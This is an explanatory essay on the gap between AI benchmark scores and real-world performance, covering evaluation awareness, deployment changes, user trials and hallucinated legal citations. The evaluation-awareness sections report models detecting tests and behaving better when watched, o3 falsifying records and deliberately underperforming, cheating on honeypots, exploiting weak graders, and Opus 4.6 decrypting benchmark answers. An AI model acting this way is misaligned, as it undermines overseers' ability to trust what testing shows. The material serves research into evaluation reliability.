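Companies sometimes publish the results of in-house tests without publishing the tests. Ganhotra gives three examples from 2026. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose the tasks or any rival's score. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its previous model on an internal coding test. Cursor promoted Composer 2.5 with scores on its own benchmark, CursorBench.

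Keeping the tasks private helps prevent leaks, as it does for FrontierCode, and such a test may well be the company's own best guide. But readers of the announcement cannot check the test or tell how many others the company ran internally before choosing which to mention. If it ran ten and reported the one with the largest improvement, the result is inflated in the same way as the best of ten Arena scores.

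### What hands-on testing is good for

The GPT-4o case is also the best argument for informal testing. Graders record only what they are set up to check, and OpenAI had not set up its graders to check for flattery. A person talking with the model can notice faults that nobody planned to test for, including ones that have no name yet.

The tester still has to recognise the fault, and a confident wrong answer about drug doses is harder to spot than an odd tone. A few hours of use are also a small sample, so they can reveal common faults with little effort but provide very limited evidence about rare ones.

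A tester who senses something odd can turn that impression into a structured test. OpenAI's staff, for instance, could have written a few hundred messages in which a user was plainly wrong, then counted how often the old and new versions of the model agreed with the user.

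## How the system in use differs from the system that was tested

Suppose OpenAI had run such a test before the GPT-4o update, and the new version had agreed with mistaken users in only 2% of the messages. OpenAI could have expected the same rate in ChatGPT only by assuming that the model responds to real users' messages as it does to testers', and that users would get the same system the company had tested. Either assumption can fail even if the questions, the answer key and the grader are all sound.

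### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Many tests are easy to spot. For example, a test might place an agent in an invented company that has only four files, one of which contains proof of fraud.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions an early case from 2024 in which Claude 3 Opus, during a retrieval task, reasoned unprompted about being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues systematically studied how models distinguish tests from real use. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the exact purpose of an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

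The simplest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to show it a conversation and ask whether the conversation comes from a test. Correct answers show that the model can tell when asked, but not that it would have considered the question unprompted. Testers can also count how often the model mentions a test in the reasoning it writes before answering, though this misses any recognition it does not write down. A third method is to compare the model's reasoning and behaviour in artificial and realistic scenarios.

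Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, checked how much awareness of being tested goes unmentioned in the written replies of six open models. They recorded each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used the average difference to score how test-like other prompts were. At each model's best layer, a random benchmark question scored as more test-like than a random message from a real user over 70% of the time (chance is 50%). Yet when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal score barely predicted which replies did.

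Benchmark questions also differ from real messages in style, so the internal score may partly reflect style. But pushing a model's activity towards the test-like end of the scale made it mention tests more often, which suggests the score also reflects something about testing.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at detecting when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues list this trend among the main developments of the past year and warn that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the firm Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

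### What the recent figures count

Several figures for leading models are now public, but they come from different tests and count different things. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed OpenAI's o3 through one stage of its training, before any safety training. Forkast reports Apollo Research's tests of later OpenAI models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI published its findings on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives a figure from them in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

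| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o3, start of the training stage | Alignment-test runs in which the model wrote that it was in such a test | 2% |
| o3, end of the training stage | The same | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5, one saved version | Samples in which the model voiced awareness of an alignment test | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Audit transcripts in which internal signs of awareness were linked to a choice the model made | 36% |
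| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Runs of one pre-release test in which the model considered whether it was in a test | 96% |

The 96% includes every run in which Mythos 5.2 raised the question, whatever it concluded. Anthropic's 43% includes only transcripts in which the awareness seems to have affected something the model did, so the share with any awareness at all is unclear, as cheema points out.

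The drop from 43% to 16% between the two GPT models is also hard to interpret, because GPT-5.6 Sol may recognise fewer tests or may just write about them less. Schoen and Nitishinskaya faced the same problem with o3 in a scenario that gives the model an incentive to falsify records. Between the end of the training stage and release, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. They could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the test.

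Such reasoning is rare in real use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in real conversations. The model showed signs of being aware of a test about as rarely as in live traffic, and far less often than in traditional tests. Something about the tests themselves therefore seems to prompt this reasoning, rather than a general tendency to suspect a test.

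Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one of Anthropic's models. The evaluator no longer trusted the results because the model's outputs so often included statements that it was being tested.

### How much recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would in use. Let t be the share of test runs in which the model believes it is in a test, and u the share of real uses in which it wrongly believes so. Let f₁ be its failure rate when it believes this, and f₀ its failure rate when it does not. If test and use are otherwise alike,

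failure rate in the test − failure rate in use = (t − u)(f₁ − f₀)

If a model fails equally often whether or not it classifies an input as a test, its test results carry over to real use, even if it detects every test. Now suppose it fails 5% of the time when it classifies an input as a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it detects 40% of tests and never misclassifies real use as a test, testers will measure a failure rate of 8%, but users will see 10%.

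Testers cannot get f₁ − f₀ just by comparing runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't, because the most artificial scenarios probably prompt the most mentions and may also be the easiest to behave well in. A proper experiment keeps the task the same and changes whether the model believes it is being tested.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this with a honeypot, a task that gives a model an obvious chance to cheat. One added line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with cheating at 57% without it and 53% with it.

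The fivefold drop comes from a single task, and peralice chose the prompt change that had looked most telling in earlier work. The research took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The other observations in the post point the same way, though. Across peralice's whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and peralice has the impression that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, a buyer who compared the two models on honeypots alone would overestimate the difference in honesty.

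Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety tests of agents with similar situations in real use, such as when an agent meets a warning or restriction partway through a job. All six models behaved well more often in real use than in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose.

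Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that this was an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the correct purpose raised the rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line described the benchmark as measuring behaviour, which is close to stating its purpose.

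OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models behave better with customers than in tests, and it is hard to be sure that a real situation and an invented one are equally difficult. The experiment on stated purposes avoids the second problem because the tasks stayed the same. Earlier evidence from o3 fits as well. In several of the scenarios that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, o3 reasoned more and more about how someone might grade it but misbehaved about as often as before. A model can recognise that it is being tested on obedience to safety rules and still wrongly conclude that the tester wants it to follow every instruction.

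Recognising a test can also distort measures of ability. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model is told that a high score will block its release. The final version of o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of runs, typically by underperforming on purpose, so a tester would have underestimated its ability. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), recognition led to overestimation instead. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, but in some cases Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

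Subtracting a standard amount for awareness cannot correct a safety score, because the effect of awareness differs between models and depends on what a model infers the tester wants. cheema's main complaint about the Mythos 5.2 system card is that it gives little or no estimate of this effect in either direction. Without an estimate, readers can conclude from the 43% that the test results are in doubt, but not by how much.

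### What changes after the test

Even a model that never suspected a test may reach customers as part of a different system. For the heating firm, any of these could change between the trial and an ordinary Tuesday in January:

- The supplier may update the model and keep the product's name, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.
- The supplier may rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's message.
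- The tools may change. A search engine will return different pages, and a new booking system may label its fields differently.
- The serving software, which sends each request to a server and runs the model there, changes whenever engineers make it faster or cheaper.
- Conversations may run longer than the test did. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and concluded that tests should match the length of real runs.
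- The product may store notes from earlier conversations and add them to the prompt, whereas the tested model started with none.

Williams and colleagues found some evidence that mismatches between the test set-up and the live product matter more than changes in what users ask. When they used replayed conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release, their largest errors came mainly from such mismatches, such as tools that behaved differently.

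### Three bugs in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude complained that its answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic attributed the problems to three separate bugs in its serving systems, according to InfoQ's summary, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, which made the bugs harder to track down. By 12 September it had found the causes and deployed fixes, according to the incident notice *Model output quality* (2025).

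Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the problem. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the finished work counts such a recovery as a success, although a user watching the model will have noticed something odd. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations that users had not reported, which made it hard for the engineers to find examples to study.

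An average can also hide a fault like this. Suppose a model normally succeeds on 90% of requests, and a bug reduces this to 70% for the 16% of requests it affects. The overall success rate falls only to 86.8%. A customer whose requests are all affected will see three times as many failures as usual, while most other customers see no change and may doubt the complaints.

### A slower agent, a forgetful one and a terse one

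In spring 2026, users complained for about six weeks about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed | Why testing did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium, to shorten long waits | 4 March to 7 April | The agent seemed less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
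| A bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | It needed an idle session, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it |
| A new instruction limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Several weeks of tests showed no loss |

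The third change was an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The original tests had evidently not covered the kind of work that the word limits harmed.

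The bug got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Once engineers started looking for the cause, they took more than a week to find it. Each of the three changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like normal variation in user feedback.

Anthropic doesn't give the share of requests affected this time. Outsiders cannot check its account, though it is detailed and unflattering enough to be believable. Providers can also only report faults they have found. The company promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version.

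### What a customer can control

A firm that uses a model through a provider's programming interface (API) can often request a fixed version, so that an update does not replace the model without warning. It can also write its own system prompt and set the reasoning effort. Using the API would have avoided the 2026 problem, which did not affect it. Choosing the same model by name inside Claude Code would not have helped, because the software around the model changed while the model stayed the same.

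Using a fixed version would not have protected anyone from the bugs of 2025, because they were in the serving systems. It also delays improvements, and providers eventually withdraw old versions, so the firm will have to test a new one.

The other thing the firm can do is keep a set of its own questions and rerun them regularly, with the same settings and through the same product that its customers use. It will need more questions than it might expect. Suppose two versions of a system disagree on 10% of questions, and the newer one is worse by three percentage points overall. For an even chance that the drop will be statistically significant, the firm needs n questions, where

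1.96 × √((0.10 − 0.03²)/n) = 0.03

n ≈ 420

For an 80% chance, it needs about 860. If it reruns the test every week and reacts to every significant drop, it should expect about one false alarm a year from run-to-run variation alone. A weekly test can also easily miss a fault that peaks for an hour.

Customers cannot see which server handled a request, what the serving software did with it, or whether the provider is testing a change on some users. In a finished product, they often cannot see the system prompt either. They do see the answers, and in 2026 Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had made it possible to find the faults. The heating firm can supply such examples if it keeps each prompt and reply, along with the date, the settings and the version it requested.

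## What happens to tested ability when people use the model

Even if the heating firm gets exactly the system it tested and nothing changes afterwards, its customers still have to use it. In a benchmark, somebody has already written out the problem with the facts needed to solve it, and the grader reads the model's answer directly. In real use, a person has to notice which facts matter, put them into words, read the reply, decide whether to believe it and then act. A customer might write that the boiler keeps cutting out but not mention that everyone in the house has headaches, which can be a sign of carbon monoxide poisoning. A model that can answer exam questions about carbon monoxide may still reply with advice about the thermostat.

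Doctors call getting such facts from patients "taking a history". *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis. Most medical benchmarks start from a well-described case, so they don't test whether a model can get that description from a patient.

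### The Oxford medical trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case.

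The researchers assigned people at random to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on either GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314). The 301 people in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

The researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario 60 times and asked it the same questions. The table compares those results with how often a relevant condition came up in the same model's conversations with people.

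| Model | Right course of action, given the full text | Relevant condition named, given the full text | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People using the chatbots did much worse than the chatbots alone. In their final answers, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds.

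The chatbots made people worse at naming the condition but had no measurable effect on what people decided to do, which matters more to a patient. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a written case. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or be too frightened to do so.

Right answers were lost at two stages. With the full text, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but only about 69% of the conversations contained one. So in roughly a quarter of cases, the user never saw a right answer that the model could have given. Users also failed to pass on many of the right answers they did see. Even if every correct final answer came from the chatbot, users gave a relevant condition in only about half of the conversations that mentioned one.

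Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models made mistakes too. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

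Users also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

### Could a cheaper test have predicted this?

A trial with more than a thousand people is slow and expensive, so the researchers checked whether two cheaper tests would have revealed the same problem. One test used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario's conditions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

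In the other test, a language model played the patient, receiving the scenario and consulting the chatbot in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also struggled to name a condition in different scenarios from the ones in which people struggled. Simulated and human scores for the course of action were weakly linked, and a ten-point rise in the simulated score went with a rise of two or three points in the human one.

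Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never. This is probably because a language model describes the same case in much the same way each time and mentions most of what it has been told, while real people leave out different things.

### From biology questions to the laboratory bench

By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which raised fears that they could help amateurs make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, on five tasks that stood in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could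 use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off.

Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Too few people finished to show whether the models helped or hurt. The confidence interval includes success rates with models from a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 40% of the model group and 19% of the control group would finish.

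The results for separate steps are more informative. People with models succeeded at growing cells 69% of the time, against 55% for the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached that step. Pooling all the tasks gives an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but it is much smaller than one might expect from the benchmark scores.

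The shortfall came partly from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and partly from how people used them or the limits of what text can teach. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a photograph. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, and those without them increasingly believed that models would have helped.

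Novices gained much more when the whole task was on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with models often scored close to or above the models working alone. The written questions already contained the details that a novice in a laboratory has to notice, and the model's text could serve as the answer without anyone carrying out a procedure by hand.

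### More code, but not as much more software

METR ran the best-known trial of AI in programming in early 2025. According to Language Log's summary, *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers' own estimates of how much AI had sped them up were unreliable.

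That result is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) published a follow-up, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

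Company records avoid that problem, because nobody has to give up AI for the study, but they lack random assignment. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to use AI to double their number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Ten months later, the average per active developer had risen from 21 a month to 44. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two stricter methods give increases of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although these methods tend to understate an effect that grows with use.

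The gain looks real. The changes became larger, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, and longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. The estimated gain from adopting AI was 44% in newer code collections, but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in those begun before 2022. This may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, got so little from AI in early 2025.

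But somebody still has to judge the code, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. But counting undone changes is a coarse measure that misses faults nobody has noticed yet and working code that a project's maintainers would have refused.

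Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced what happens to the extra code after developers write it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted AI with a similar one a year earlier. Developers using all the available kinds of AI tool saved 180% more sets of changes, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

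Their explanation is that AI speeds up writing code much more than the human work that follows, such as review. They express this as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, and estimate it at 0.25. At that value, and with equal weight on both inputs for simplicity, output Y depends on code X and human effort H as follows:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, output (Y) is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

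A 30% increase in releases is still substantial, but it is less clear whether users benefit. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find them.

People who can already judge code seem to gain the most. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study by Daniotti and colleagues, which found that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for a larger share of their code, but all of the measured gain went to experienced ones.

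### Why people accept wrong answers

People can correct a model only if they can tell which of its answers are wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how well people and models do this. They showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to different words. Users do not normally see these probabilities.

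The comparison uses AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The three models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the people reading their explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it did not reach the reader. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

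Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. But people responded sensibly when the explanation began with words such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the judgments in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were much closer to the truth. This did not help people answer the questions correctly themselves, because they could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one.

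A product can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time, and were more overconfident on harder questions.

Newer models often show a version of their reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this helps users spot mistakes, with 125 high-school graduates and problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight of a model's answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The table shows how often they accepted the answers, calculated from the published precision and recall.

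| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against an answer really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because people who saw the model's full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly as those who saw the arguments (60.4%, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer). With 25 people in each group, chance could explain the whole difference from the answer-only group. More strikingly, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers whatever they saw.

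Explanations may also make people think they understand the model better than they do. In a small study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61% to 63%.

Having an answer available also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), asked people difficult questions about films and let some of them consult a model that was usually wrong on those questions. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. With AI, they declined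 3% of the time and were right 9% of the time. When people with AI were paid for accuracy, they still declined only 8% of the time and were right only 16% of the time. Because the researchers deliberately chose questions that the model got wrong, the fall in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of AI advice in general. But it does show that people's own doubts rarely protected them from a wrong answer.

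*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) varied whether an AI gave people right or wrong answers to reasoning puzzles. Access to the AI raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered their accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. People accepted 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*. If the two effects stayed the same at any mix of right and wrong answers, people would do better with the AI than without it if it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Accepting almost every answer can therefore raise accuracy on average, though it offers little protection when the model is wrong.

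### What a better model would fix

The Oxford researchers collected their data in autumn 2024, using models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Such delays are common in medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial had tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Dismissing trials solely because they tested old models would leave hardly any randomised evidence.

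Some of the failures in these trials clearly depend on the model. Even with the full text, the Oxford models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time. A better model would presumably choose correctly more often, give more consistent advice about a bleed around the brain, and produce fewer wrong DNA sequences. METR's developers went from a measured slowdown to a probable speed-up within about a year, although their habits changed along with the models.

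Whether missing facts get asked for also depends partly on the model. *PSEBench* (2026) tests whether models can sort reports of patient safety incidents, including whether they notice missing information and pass unclear cases to a person. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both classified the reports well, but GPT-5 scored only 12.8% for passing on unclear cases, against 79.7% for GPT-5.5. A newer model can evidently be much better at this, but a buyer who looked only at the classification scores would not have known that GPT-5 did poorly at it.

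How much users gain from a better model depends on the task. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people saw the same complete question as the model and usually accepted its answer. With GPT-3.5 they got 51% right, and the model got 52%. A better model would have raised their scores almost point for point. In the Oxford trial, people had to describe the case themselves and then choose among several suggestions. Suppose a new model asked good enough questions to mention a relevant condition in every conversation, but users still adopted it in only half of them. Their success rate would rise from about a third to a half, while the model's own score would be close to 100%. Raising users' success rate further would require clearer replies, such as one firm recommendation instead of several possibilities, or users who were better at choosing.

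Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models will do better with real users or only widen the gap. The experiments on wrong answers give some reason for optimism. If users accept 80% of a model's errors, a model that is wrong 10% of the time will leave them with a wrong answer in 8% of cases. If users accepted only half as many of the errors, that would fall to 4%. If instead the model were wrong only 2% of the time, users who still accepted 80% of its errors would be left with a wrong answer in 1.6% of cases, and in no more than 2% even if they stopped checking altogether.

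That calculation works only if the error rate comes from questions like the ones users ask. The heating firm may find that a new model answers 98% of the firm's well-written test questions correctly. But the customer with the faulty boiler has not mentioned the headaches, so the 98% does not apply to that conversation unless the model asks whether anyone in the house feels ill. The model also has to persuade the customer to turn the boiler off.

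## What unpredictable behaviour costs the people who rely on it

If the model gives that customer advice about the thermostat and the boiler stays on, the family may fall seriously ill, the firm may face a claim, and the model's developer will probably point to its terms of use. Most errors do far less damage. But even a firm whose model never hurts anyone has to pay somebody to look for wrong answers, because it can't predict when they will occur.

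### Invented cases in court

Courts are a good place to see what happens when people act on a model's wrong answers, because opposing lawyers look up the cases cited against them and judges publish their reasons. The best-known decision is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in June 2023. According to Damien Charlotin's online database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lawyers with limited access to federal case law used ChatGPT to research a brief in an injury claim against an airline. The brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, the lawyers stood by the cases and handed in copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge punished them for defending the mistake as well as for making it. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

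A benchmark of legal knowledge would not have shown them whether a model names real cases. MMLU's law questions are multiple-choice, so a model only has to answer with a letter.

With a few exceptions, Charlotin lists only decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The counts below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the database itself and a post by the software vendor Vaquill.

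| Date | Cases listed | Cases added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

About two-thirds of the cases in the October total come from the United States. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth in 2025, because it should also have turned up many more cases from earlier years. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show whether models were making more errors or more lawyers were using them. Since December 2025 the list has grown at a steady five cases a day. Lawyers may have become more careful, or Charlotin may not have had time to add more cases.

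Penalties vary widely. A court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and added costs. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In New York, a judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports. In an appeal against a murder conviction, where the client had far more to lose than the lawyer, New Mexico's highest court fined the lawyer after ChatGPT generated false police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

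In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service, the government body that prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, had made the same mistake by citing an imaginary precedent to the High Court. Two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". According to the report, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian understands that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may never have decided to consult a language model, and an office rule about chatbots might not have prevented the error.

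### Tools built for legal research

Legal publishers sell tools with a safeguard called retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a library of real documents and passes what it finds to a model, which writes the answer. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested several of these tools in 2024 and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, figures that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes.

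In these rates, Magesh and colleagues counted invented cases together with answers that got the law wrong or cited a real source that did not support the claim. They also asked some questions based on false premises, which practising lawyers may rarely do. Models have improved so much since 2024 that the figures are a poor guide to the tools now on sale.

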